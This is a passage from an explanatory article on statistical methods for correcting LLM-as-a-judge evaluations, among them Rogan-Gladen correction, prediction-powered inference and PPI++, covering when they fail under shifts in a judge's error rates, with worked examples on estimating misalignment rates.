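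Lee and colleagues point out that correction also gives better results than the raw rates for GPT-4.1 when 40% of the votes are used for calibration. This is partly because the raw rates then come from a smaller test set and are less accurate. The corrected ranking was right in 75% of those splits, still less often than the raw ranking from the larger test set.

### More than two categories

A judge that sorts outputs into several categories has an error rate for every combination of human label and judge label. Suppose a judge labels outputs fine, borderline or harmful, with these probabilities:

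| Judge's label | If people label it fine | If people label it borderline | If people label it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Borderline | 8% | 70% | 15% |
| Harmful | 2% | 10% | 80% |

Each row gives one equation. The share that the judge labels fine, for example, should be

0.90 × true share fine + 0.20 × true share borderline + 0.05 × true share harmful

If the judge's raw shares are 75.25% fine, 17.65% borderline and 7.1% harmful, solving the three equations gives true shares of 80%, 15% and 5%. In matrix notation, the raw shares equal the confusion matrix times the true shares, so

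corrected shares = (confusion matrix)⁻¹ × raw shares

With two categories, this is the Rogan-Gladen correction again. It works only if the matrix has an inverse, which in the two-category case means that J isn't zero.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated papers with six possible review scores, using a judge that favoured the middle of the scale and a calibration set of 200. These are the average counts over ten repetitions:

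| Score | True count | Raw count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 39.8 | 53.7 |
| Reject | 150 | 127.1 | 149.9 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 321.6 | 279.9 |
| Weak accept | 250 | 311.7 | 264.5 |
| Accept | 200 | 156.5 | 195.0 |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43.2 | 57.0 |

The correction greatly reduced the error for four of the scores, but for "weak reject" and "strong accept" it produced an error of about the same size in the opposite direction. The corrected counts were also much noisier. The standard error for "weak reject" was 11.8 even after averaging ten repetitions, which implies that the count in a single study would vary by about 37 papers. Six categories require 30 separate error rates, which is a lot to estimate from 200 labels. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or, if the categories are ordered, assuming that the judge is never off by more than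 one or two categories.

### Certifying that a failure rate is below a threshold

Sometimes a team only needs to show that a model fails less often than some tolerance. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build a hypothesis test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and certifies the model only if the judge's verdicts would be very unlikely under that assumption.

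Instead of correcting the raw rate, they convert the tolerance into the raw rate that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit. They then subtract an allowance for sampling error, which for a 5% risk of wrongly certifying such a model gives

highest passing raw rate = false-alarm rate + J × tolerance − 1.645 × standard error

The standard error combines the three sources of uncertainty from the variance formula and is calculated as if the true rate equalled the tolerance. It omits the formula's division by J² because the comparison is between raw rates.

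Suppose the team in the worked example wants to certify that fewer than 10% of a model's outputs are misaligned. If the true rate were exactly 10%, the judge would flag 16.1% of outputs. Subtracting the allowance of 2.5 points gives a threshold of 13.6%. The judge flagged 12.1%, so the model passes, though it would have failed if the team had compared the raw rate directly with the 10% limit. With a limit of 8%, the threshold drops to 12.0% and the model narrowly fails. Using only the 400 human labels, the team would have certified it at 8%.

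Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a good model. When both samples are large, J² has to exceed

[tolerance² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / true rate + (1 − tolerance)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / (1 − true rate)] / [true rate × (1 − true rate)]

For the 8% tolerance, J² is 0.67 and the expression comes to about 1.6, so the judge falls well short.

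In simulations by Feng and colleagues, with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, the test kept wrongful certifications at about the intended 5%. It did the same in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of a chatbot's answers. When the judge was accurate, the test certified good models considerably more often than a test using only human labels. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually certified them even more often. Feng and colleagues prefer their own test because it shows which of the judge's error rates is limiting the result.

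The paper describes the 5% risk as guaranteed, but its theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only as the sample sizes grow. It also warns that the normal approximation behind the test can fail when the calibration set is extremely small or failures are rare, and suggests exact intervals for those cases.

### Judges whose error rates are only bounded

In all of these experiments, a version of the test that used the judge's true error rates outperformed every practical method. Feng and colleagues call the difference the "oracle gap". Nobody knows the error rates exactly, but a team may be able to rule out some values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such limits to make the estimate less noisy.

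Their method looks for the true rate θ, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f that together make the observed counts most probable. For the worked example, that means maximising

18 log(θs) + 2 log(θ(1 − s)) + 30 log((1 − θ)f) + 350 log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + 484 log(r) + 3,516 log(1 − r)

where r = f + (s − f)θ is the raw rate those values imply. The first four terms come from the calibration set and the last two from the test set. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this uses the fact that people labelled 20 of the 400 outputs misaligned. Even without any limits on s and f, the margin of error in the example would be about 1.8 points, better than the 2.1 from human labels alone and about half that of the Rogan-Gladen correction. If s and f were known exactly, it would be 1.1.

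Shen and colleagues then restrict s and f to plausible ranges. These could come from earlier work with the judge, but in their experiments they calculate them from the calibration set as 75% credible intervals, treating every error rate as equally likely before seeing the labels. In the example, this would limit the search to a sensitivity between 0.78 and 0.94 and a false-alarm rate between 6.5% and 9.7%. The ranges narrow with more labels.

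On data about toxic comments and chatbot safety, the limits reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that didn't use them, including prediction-powered ones. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced mean squared error by up to 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the safety data. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A 9% reduction in mean squared error lowers the typical error by less than 5%, and a 30% reduction lowers it by about 16%.

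The risk is that the true error rates may lie outside the ranges. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case where the team fixes each error rate at a single value, and show that a wrong value biases the estimate however much data the team collects. For rare behaviour, the false-alarm rate matters most. In the worked example, setting it one percentage point too low would raise the estimated misalignment rate by almost 0.9 points, while setting sensitivity one point too low would change the estimate by less than 0.05 points. Shen and colleagues' theory doesn't cover ranges calculated from the same labels as the estimate, so the evidence for that version comes only from the experiments.

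## How does prediction-powered inference correct a judge?

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a judge's measurements using one number from the calibration set, the average gap between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. It doesn't estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity, as the Rogan-Gladen correction does. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine-made predictions, for example of protein structures.

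### Adding the average gap

Count each positive label or verdict as 1 and each negative as 0. Then

PPI estimate = judge's average on the test set + average of (human label − judge verdict) on the calibration set

In the worked example, the judge flagged 12.1% of the test set. In the calibration set, people labelled 20 outputs misaligned and the judge flagged 48, so the average gap between the human and judge labels is (20 − 48)/400, or −7.0 points. Adding this gap to 12.1% gives a PPI estimate of 5.1%.

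This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Over repeated random samples, the first part averages to the judge's long-run rate and the second to the true rate minus the judge's long-run rate, so the judge's rate cancels when they are added. For example, a judge that flags everything contributes 100% from the test set and −95 points from the calibration set, which leaves 5%. The judge's quality affects only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample.

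The cancellation works only if the judge flags outputs at the same long-run rate in both sets, so the labelled outputs have to be a random sample of the outputs the team is measuring. Suppose the team had instead chosen 200 misaligned and 200 acceptable outputs. People would label 50% of these misaligned and the judge would flag about 49%, so PPI would add one percentage point to the raw rate and report about 13%. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which needs only the judge's error rates, would still give about 5%. PPI also assumes that nobody fitted the judge to the calibration labels, which is another reason to keep the tuning set separate.

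### The variance of PPI

The two parts of the estimate come from separate samples, so their variances add:

variance = variance of the judge's verdicts / test outputs + variance of (human label − judge verdict) / calibration outputs

In the example, the verdicts have a variance of 0.121 × 0.879, or 0.106, which adds little to the total once divided by 4,000. The gap is 1 for the 2 misses, −1 for the 30 false alarms and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 32/400 − 0.07², or 0.075. Dividing that by 400, adding the two terms and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.46 points. The margin of error (half the width of the 95% interval) is 2.9 points.

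That margin is narrower than the 3.5 points from the Rogan-Gladen correction but wider than the 2.1 points from the human labels alone. The human estimate depends on the count of misaligned outputs, which is 20, while PPI depends on the count of disagreements, which is 32, and the larger count varies more. When the behaviour is rare and the test set is large, PPI therefore helps only if the judge disagrees with people less often than the behaviour occurs. A judge with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99 would disagree with people on 1.5% of outputs, and PPI's margin would be 1.4 points.

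### Letting the judge count for less

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this problem by giving the judge's scores a weight. For an average, their estimate is

PPI++ estimate = human average on the calibration set + weight × (judge's average on the test set − judge's average on the calibration set)

A weight of 1 gives PPI, with the terms in a different order, and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the difference in brackets is zero on average. In a single sample, a nonzero difference suggests that the calibration set is unrepresentative. If the judge had flagged 15% of the calibration set and 12.1% of the test set, the calibration set probably contained more misaligned outputs than usual, and the human average should come down a little, by an amount that depends on the weight.

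Let V be the variance of the judge's verdicts, C the covariance between verdicts and human labels, n the number of calibration outputs and N the number of test outputs. Then

variance = [variance of human labels − 2 × weight × C + weight² × (1 + n/N) × V] / n

This is a parabola in the weight, and its lowest point is at

best weight = C / [(1 + n/N) × V]

If the verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, C and the best weight are both zero, so the estimate uses only the human labels. In practice the team estimates C from the calibration set, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. A judge whose verdicts tend to be the opposite of the human labels gets a negative weight and can still be useful.

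In the example, C is 0.045 − 0.05 × 0.12, or 0.039, and the best weight is 0.34. The estimate is 5.03% and the margin of error is 1.8 points. With yes-or-no verdicts the weight has a simple interpretation. People found 37.5% of the flagged outputs misaligned and 0.6% of the passed ones, so a flag raises the chance of misalignment by 37 points. An extra flag in the test set should therefore count as a bit more than a third of a misaligned output. PPI counts it as a whole one. (The weight is 0.34 and not 0.37 because the test set is finite.)

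At the best weight, the variance is the human-only variance multiplied by

1 − (correlation between judge and human)² / (1 + n/N)

The judge's correlation of 0.55 reduces the variance by 28%, and the margin of error by 15%.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic simulated judges whose scores were the true values, which had a standard deviation of 1, plus noise. PPI++ performed like PPI when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and much like human labels alone when it had a standard deviation of 2. PPI++ improved most on both methods at noise levels between these. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, PPI and human labels alone are about equally precise, and giving the judge's scores the best weight, about one half, roughly halves the variance of either method.

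### Why the intervals differ

The Rogan-Gladen correction turns out to be another member of this family. If a team applies it to the calibration set, using error rates estimated from that same set, it returns exactly the human rate of 5%. Every further point on the raw rate adds 1/J points to the corrected rate. The correction is therefore the PPI++ formula with a weight of 1/J, which is 1.22 here, and the four estimates differ only in how much weight they give the judge:

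| Method | Weight on the judge | Estimate | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 5.0% | 2.1 |
| PPI++ | 0.34 | 5.0% | 1.8 |
| PPI | 1 | 5.1% | 2.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.22 | 5.1% | 3.5 |

The extra variance grows with the square of the distance between a method's weight and the best weight. That distance is 0.34 for human labels alone, 0.66 for PPI and 0.88 for Rogan-Gladen. PPI is less precise than human labels alone whenever the best weight is below one half. The Rogan-Gladen weight rises with 1/J as judges get worse, although a worse judge should get less weight.

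A different choice of labels helps more than any change of weight. If the team labels 200 flagged and 200 passed outputs and weights each group by its share of the test set, the margin falls to about 1.3 points. A random draw of 400 contains only 48 flagged outputs, which is a small sample for estimating what share of flags are correct. That uncertainty contributes 0.85 points to the standard error of the overall rate, and labelling 200 flagged outputs cuts it to 0.41. The passed outputs now have fewer labels, but nearly all of them are fine, so their contribution rises only from 0.35 to 0.47. (Independent contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.)

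All these margins assume that the estimates vary like a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation when people have found only two misses. An exact 95% interval for the share of passed outputs that are misaligned, based on 2 in 352, runs from 0.07% to 2.0%. Misses might therefore account for between 0.1 and 1.8 points of the true rate. The best estimate is 0.5, so the range extends much further above it than below, which a symmetrical interval can't show. The problem is worse in the design with 200 passed outputs, where people should expect to find about one miss and each miss adds 0.44 points to the estimate. About a third of the time they would find none, and the formula would then report a margin of only 0.9 points, even though zero misses in 200 is consistent with a miss share of up to 1.8%. The 1.3-point margin is useful for planning a study, but the team should use a method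 suited to small counts for the published interval.

### Older relatives

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues note that, for averages, PPI is an existing method from survey sampling called the difference estimator. An auditor uses the same idea to estimate the value of a company's inventory, adjusting the recorded value of every item by the average error in a checked sample.

PPI++ corresponds to a control variate, a technique for making simulations more precise. The analyst measures a second quantity whose average is already known, checks how far the simulation's average is from the known one, and adjusts the main result in proportion. The best proportion is again a covariance divided by a variance. For a language-model judge, the second quantity is the judge's score, and its average over the large test set is almost known. Researchers who work on missing data would treat the unlabelled outputs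 as having missing labels and use augmented inverse propensity weighting, which for a random sample amounts to a weight of 1/(1 + n/N), or 0.91 in the example.

The two PPI papers extend the correction from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, without any assumptions about how the model makes its errors.

### Stratified PPI

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea of choosing labels by group. A judge might be reliable on questions with one well-known answer and poor on open-ended ones, and a single weight would be a compromise between the two. The method divides the outputs into strata, runs PPI++ in each with its own weight, and combines the results in proportion to each stratum's size.

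It also tells the team where to spend its labels. The best number for a stratum is proportional to

share of all outputs × standard deviation of (human label − weight × judge score)

For the two strata in the worked example, this gives 188 flagged and 212 passed outputs, so the even split was already close to ideal. When the strata are the judge's own yes-or-no verdicts, the judge's score is constant within each stratum, so the weight has no effect and the whole gain over PPI++ comes from reallocating labels between strata. A judge that outputs a probability allows finer strata, and its scores can still vary within each one, so the weights can help too.

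The standard deviations are unknown before labelling, so Fisch and colleagues suggest estimating them from the judge's confidence. If that confidence is badly calibrated, the team allocates its labels poorly and loses precision, but its confidence intervals remain valid.

They tested the method on summaries (does the source support the summary?), on answers to questions (is the answer correct, and does the linked document support it?) and on photographs of galaxies (is this one a spiral?), each time dividing the judge's scores into ten equal groups. PPI++ gave narrower intervals than human labels alone, and stratifying narrowed them further. At best, the reduction in width rose from 10% to 20% on the summaries, from 20% to 30% on the answers and from 25% to 35% on the galaxies. They also show theoretically that stratifying with proportional sampling can't do worse than PPI++ in large samples,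 although it does no better if the strata are uninformative. The team has to choose the strata before it collects the labels, so it can't use the method, as they describe it, on a calibration set that already exists.

### Comparing PPI with error-rate correction

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses efficiency theory to find the lowest variance that a well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples, given a random calibration set and a large test set. To reach it, the value an estimator uses for each verdict must be the share of outputs with that verdict that people would label positive. In the worked example, these values are 37.5% for a flag and 0.6% for a pass.

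PPI in effect uses 100% and 0%, so it reaches the optimum only with a perfect judge. PPI++ fits a straight line through the values. With a yes-or-no judge there are only two values, so a line always fits and PPI++ is optimal at its best weight. The maximum-likelihood estimate from the previous section is also optimal, which is why it had the same margin of 1.8 points.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and a judge with J above zero, PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction at every true rate, with a tie only if the judge is perfect. This is because the best weight never exceeds 1, so PPI's weight of 1 is closer to it than Rogan-Gladen's weight of 1/J, which is above 1 for any imperfect judge.

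In their simulations, people labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of 2,000 outputs, true rates ran from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Intervals from PPI, PPI++ and maximum likelihood contained the true rate about as often as they should, while Rogan-Gladen intervals in many cases contained it more often than necessary. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When both were 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. These judges are weak, with a J of 0.2 to 0.6, and dividing by J widens intervals most when J is small. In the worked example, where J is 0.82, the Rogan-Gladen interval is about twice as wide as the PPI++ interval.

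They then tried the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and each of 1,000 random splits used 10% of the votes for calibration:

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval, in points | Share of intervals containing the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate | not comparable | from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and models |
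| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 | slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 | about 90% |

A Rogan-Gladen interval that covers most of the range from 0% to 100% is almost useless, but the PPI++ intervals aren't impressive either. The calibration sets contained only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula, those votes alone would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. Neither judge seems to have added any precision. The theory predicts this for judges as weak as these, whose estimated J was between 0.14 and 0.46. PPI++ protected the estimate from the judges' errors, which is useful, but the team could have done without the judges.

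The lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes a weaker claim than the theorem. It describes calibration with human labels as "often, though not always" more reliable than modelling the error rates. The theorem covers large samples, yes-or-no verdicts and a calibration set drawn at random from the same outputs. The earlier example with 200 misaligned and 200 acceptable outputs shows what can happen when the calibration set isn't drawn that way.

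Chen and colleagues compute their intervals on the log-odds scale and then convert them back to percentages. This keeps the intervals between 0% and 100% and makes them longer on the side toward 50%. In the worked example, it changes the PPI++ interval from 3.2%–6.9% to 3.5%–7.2%. This method handles the skew better, but it adds no information about misses that nobody has found.

### Ratings

Both formulas work unchanged for ratings. If people rate the calibration outputs half a point lower than the judge on average, PPI lowers the judge's average on the test set by half a point. PPI++ multiplies differences in the judge's ratings by a weight, which also allows for a judge that uses a different scale.

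A straight line may not be the best description of how human ratings vary with judge scores. If outputs that a judge scores 1, 2 and 3 have average human ratings of 1, 2 and 9, PPI++ remains valid, but its line misses all three points. Chen and colleagues simulated cases like this and found that the intervals were narrowest when they estimated the average human rating separately for each judge score, or fitted a smooth curve. When the averages were evenly spaced at 1, 2 and 3, all the corrected methods gave intervals of the same width. Estimating separate averages requires enough human labels at every score, so it suits a three-point scale better than a hundred-point one.

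### Hypothesis tests

Researchers who compare two models usually want a significance test as well as two corrected averages. The corrected difference in means is the difference between the models' PPI estimates. In the earlier example, the judge's misalignment rates were 17% for model A and 7% for model B, while people's rate was 5% for both. The gaps (people's rate minus the judge's) are −12 and −2 points, and applying each model's own gap brings both estimates to 5%. Applying the pooled gap of −7 points to both would give 10% and 0%, which preserves the entire spurious difference of 10 points.

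Arawjo provides corrected versions of nine standard tests, including t-tests, analysis of variance and four rank-based tests. PPI averages a gap for each output, but in three of the rank tests an output's rank depends on all the others, so there is no such gap to average. For the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two independent groups, Arawjo instead corrects the probability that a random output from one group scores higher than a random output from the other. Arawjo adapts the Wilcoxon and Kruskal-Wallis tests similarly. The Friedman test ranks scores only within each item, so PPI can correct the average ranks directly. For yes-or-no verdicts, Arawjo has validated only Welch's t-test and the paired t-test.

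To measure false positives, Arawjo ran each corrected test in 2,046 simulated situations with no true difference, combining several kinds of judge bias with different amounts of noise and different sample sizes. When the items with human labels were chosen at random, false-positive rates stayed close to the intended 5%, and the tests detected real differences more often than tests on the human labels alone. Arawjo also used these simulations to check a shortcut in which a researcher replaces the judge's score with the human label wherever there is one and runs an ordinary test on the mixture. The shortcut produced too many false positives because most of the scores still came from the biased judge.

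### Rankings

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by human votes, which leave a lot of uncertainty about the ranks. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun et al., 2026) cites a snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026 in which the top model's plausible ranks ran from 1 to 29. A judge could vote on many more answers, but ordinary PPI requires the human votes to be a random sample of comparisons. Platforms break this requirement when they choose which models to compare partly based on earlier votes.

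PP-Rank divides each human vote's weight by the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models at that moment, so that rarely chosen pairs count as much as popular ones. It applies the same factor to the correction for the judge's errors, and gives every pair its own PPI++ weight. It usually produces Bradley-Terry scores, in which the difference between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. In large samples, PP-Rank is never less precise than the equivalent method without a judge. In experiments with synthetic data, it cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision. As long as the judge is imperfect, the platform has to keep choosing some pairs at random, because it can't measure the judge's errors on a comparison it no longer makes.

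*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applies the method to search-engine rankings. The measure is the share of a query's top four results that are relevant. People label results one at a time, but the measure is calculated per query, so the judge's probabilities for the four results have to be combined into one score. Divekar does this by summing over every possible pattern of relevant results, which for this measure is equivalent to averaging the four probabilities. On a public set of shopping searches, adding a judge's scores for 60,000 queries to 30 human-annotated ones reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Using 3,000 judged queries worked almost as well, because once there are a hundred times as many judged queries as human-annotated ones, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

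### Small calibration sets

PPI++ is guaranteed to be no worse than human labels alone only in large samples. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that PPI performs poorly with very few labels, sometimes worse than the labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that PPI++ beats human labels alone exactly when the correlation between judge and human exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels.

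The team has to estimate the weight, and an estimate from a handful of labels is noisy. For normally distributed scores and a very large test set, a standard result for control variates shows that estimating the weight multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3). The judge then helps only if its squared correlation with people's scores exceeds 1/(n − 2), which requires a correlation above 0.28 with 15 labels, 0.19 with 30 and 0.05 with 400. These thresholds are low, so for well-behaved ratings, estimating the weight usually increases the variance only modestly. But the confidence interval can also be too narrow, because the team uses the same labels to choose the weight and to measure the variance, and it chooses the weight that minimizes the measured variance.

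Eyre and Madras propose two regression-based variants of PPI that aim to reduce variance when labels are few. Arawjo's software pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value, as described earlier, and widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the weight. Another option is to split the calibration set, estimate the weight on one part and apply it to the other. This avoids using the same labels for both steps, but leaves fewer labels for each.

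The simplest remedy is to fix the weight beforehand, for instance by using the tuning set. The judge probably looks better on the tuning set than it really is, so the weight will be a little too high, but a wrong weight can't bias the estimate and rarely reduces precision much. In the worked example, any weight between 0.2 and 0.5 gives a margin of error of at most 1.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the best weight.

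Neither PPI nor PPI++ helps much when the behaviour is rare. With 30 random labels and a true rate of 5%, people will sometimes find no misaligned outputs. The estimated covariance is then zero, so PPI++ gives the judge no weight and reports a rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. Plain PPI would report a nonzero margin, but the judge would have flagged only three or four of the 30 labelled outputs, and one flag more or less would move the estimate by more than 3 percentage points. A team in this position needs more labels.

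## When do the corrections fail?

Each correction estimates some quantity on the calibration set and applies it to the test set, so it works only if that quantity is the same in both. If people have just labelled a random sample of the outputs the team wants to measure, the quantity will be the same apart from sampling error. But labels are expensive, so teams reuse old ones for a new model, a new set of prompts or next month's traffic, where the quantity may be different.

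### What each method assumes

The Rogan-Gladen correction reuses the judge's sensitivity and specificity from earlier data. It still works when the share of misaligned outputs changes, as long as the judge flags the same fraction of misaligned outputs and the same fraction of fine outputs as before. PPI reuses the average gap between human labels and verdicts, which equals the misses minus the false alarms as a share of all outputs. This gap changes with the share of misaligned outputs, even if the judge's error rates stay the same, because the number of misses depends on how many outputs are misaligned.

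Suppose the team in the worked example reuses its 400 labels on new outputs. Either the true rate has risen from 5% to 20%, or it is still 5% but the judge's false-alarm rate has doubled:

| Method | What has to stay the same | Estimate if the true rate is now 20% | Estimate if it is still 5% but false alarms have doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | True rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| PPI++ | Human average minus about a third of the judge's average | 9.1% | 7.5% |
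| PPI | Human average minus the judge's average | 17.3% | 12.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 20.0% | 14.1% |

A method that gives the judge more weight follows a real change in behaviour more closely, but a change in the judge's errors also biases its estimate more. Rogan-Gladen is exactly right in the first case and furthest off in the second. The team can't tell from the verdicts which change has happened, because the raw rate rises in both cases.

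Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with a true accuracy of 50% and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%, keeping the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. The raw rate was always biased. PPI, the human labels alone, and a method that assumes the share of correct flags stays the same were biased whenever the two accuracies differed. With the judge from their main simulation (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), PPI would give an estimate of 40% when the calibration set's accuracy was 25%, and 60% when it was 75%.

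This is a good argument for the Rogan-Gladen correction if the judge's error rates are constant. The simulation held them constant, so it can't show how often they are constant in practice.

### Why error rates change when the judge does not

Lee and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that researchers normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets. The assumption can still fail when they do, because sensitivity and specificity are averages over many kinds of output, and the mix can differ between the sets. Suppose that 60 of the 380 fine outputs in the worked example are refusals that describe a danger in detail, and that the judge wrongly flags 24 of them (40%) but only 6 of the other 320 (2%). Suppose also that a new model writes such refusals twice as often. The judge's error rate on each kind of output stays the same, but its overall false-alarm rate rises from 8% to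 14%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates then gives an estimate of about 12% misalignment, when the true rate is still 5%.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type could break the assumption in this way. They suggest estimating a separate confusion matrix for each group, such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and then combining the results. That would work in the example if the team knew that detailed refusals were the problem and had enough labels for them, but it would not help with a difference nobody had thought of.

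### Sharing calibration between models

Shared calibration means using a judge's error rates, estimated on one model's outputs, to correct another model's scores. It appeals to teams that already have labels for their current model and want to test a possible replacement. Fiedler studied shared calibration when the judge's error rates differ between the two models.

If both models get the same correction, the false-alarm rate cancels when the team subtracts one corrected rate from the other:

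corrected difference = difference in raw rates / J

Shared calibration therefore enlarges the raw difference between two models without changing which one looks better. This is correct if the judge has the same error rates on both models, because the judge's errors then multiply every real difference by J, and dividing by J reverses that. But if part of the raw difference arises because the judge's error rates differ between the models, dividing by J enlarges that part too. Fiedler shows that switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid this. To stay unbiased with shared calibration, PPI++ would have to use a weight of 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan-Gladen.

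For a single model corrected with another model's error rates, the error in large samples is

[true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity] / J

where each difference is the corrected model's value minus the labelled model's, and J is the labelled model's. Take the earlier example in which people found 5% misalignment in both model A and model B, but the judge raised 25 false alarms on A and 5 on B. If the team has labels only for B, it will report 5% for B and 16.4% for A. The raw gap was 10 points and the corrected gap is 11.4.

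Fiedler simulated comparisons in which model B was truly 5 points more accurate than model A, first varying the judge's J and then the difference in J between the models. With a difference of only 0.05, intervals from shared calibration contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate values of J, and the problem got worse as J fell. With J fixed at 0.3 for model A, the bias grew steadily with the difference. By the time the difference reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one and its intervals had lower coverage. Giving each model its own Rogan-Gladen correction removed most of the systematic bias but left a lot of noise. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept its coverage close to 95% throughout. (These were favourable conditions for it, since the simulated data matched its assumptions.)

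### A comparison that pointed the wrong way

Fiedler then tried the methods on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each answer's reasoning with the final choice removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. For shared calibration, Fiedler treated Qwen as the current model and Gemma 3 as the challenger, and used labels only for Qwen.

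With Mistral Large as the judge, these were the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
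| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, separate calibration, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction was calculated as if the judge accepted nearly all correct answers from either model, so it counted the correct Gemma answers that the judge rejected as wrong, then divided by a J of 0.38. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%, but the true figure was 76.6%. The other judge gave a similar result, with a shared-calibration estimate of −21.8 points and an interval also entirely below zero.

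PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the lead at about three times its true value, and three of its four biology intervals (two judges, two labelling budgets) missed the true value. PPI++ is unbiased when the calibration set is a random sample, so the cause was probably an unlucky sample. The judge's J on Gemma's answers is only 0.09, so it adds almost no information, and the estimate mostly reflects how Gemma did on the questions drawn for the calibration set. Both judges used the same split, so their similar overshoots are not independent evidence of a flaw in the method. They do show that any method offers little protection against an unlucky sample when the judge is this weak and labels are few.

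### Why J and the difference in J are warnings, not pass marks

Fiedler proposes J for every model and the difference in J between models as diagnostics, each with a confidence interval. A low J is a sign that corrected estimates will be unstable. A difference clearly above or below zero is a reason not to share calibration between models. In biology, both warning signs were obvious from the J values given earlier.

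In mathematics neither warning appeared, since J was moderate and the intervals for the difference in J between the two models included zero. Shared calibration still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity and specificity were each about 6 points lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. By Fiedler's formula, these differences account for 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which shared calibration underestimated Gemma's accuracy. The interval for the difference in sensitivity excluded zero, but the interval for the difference in J did not, because J also depends on the much noisier estimate of specificity.

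A judge can even have the same J on two models but very different error rates. If its sensitivity is 10 points higher on one model and its specificity 10 points lower, J is identical, but at a J of 0.5 shared calibration is off by 20 points whatever the true rate. Fiedler reports a similar case in an appendix. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers, while its sensitivity was slightly higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet shared calibration gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points instead of 1.2. Teams should therefore check sensitivity and specificity separately for differences between models.

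It also makes more sense to put the plausible differences into the error formula than to ask whether an interval includes zero, which can happen simply because the interval is wide. Even with about 430 labelled answers per model in mathematics, Mistral Large's interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to +0.02.

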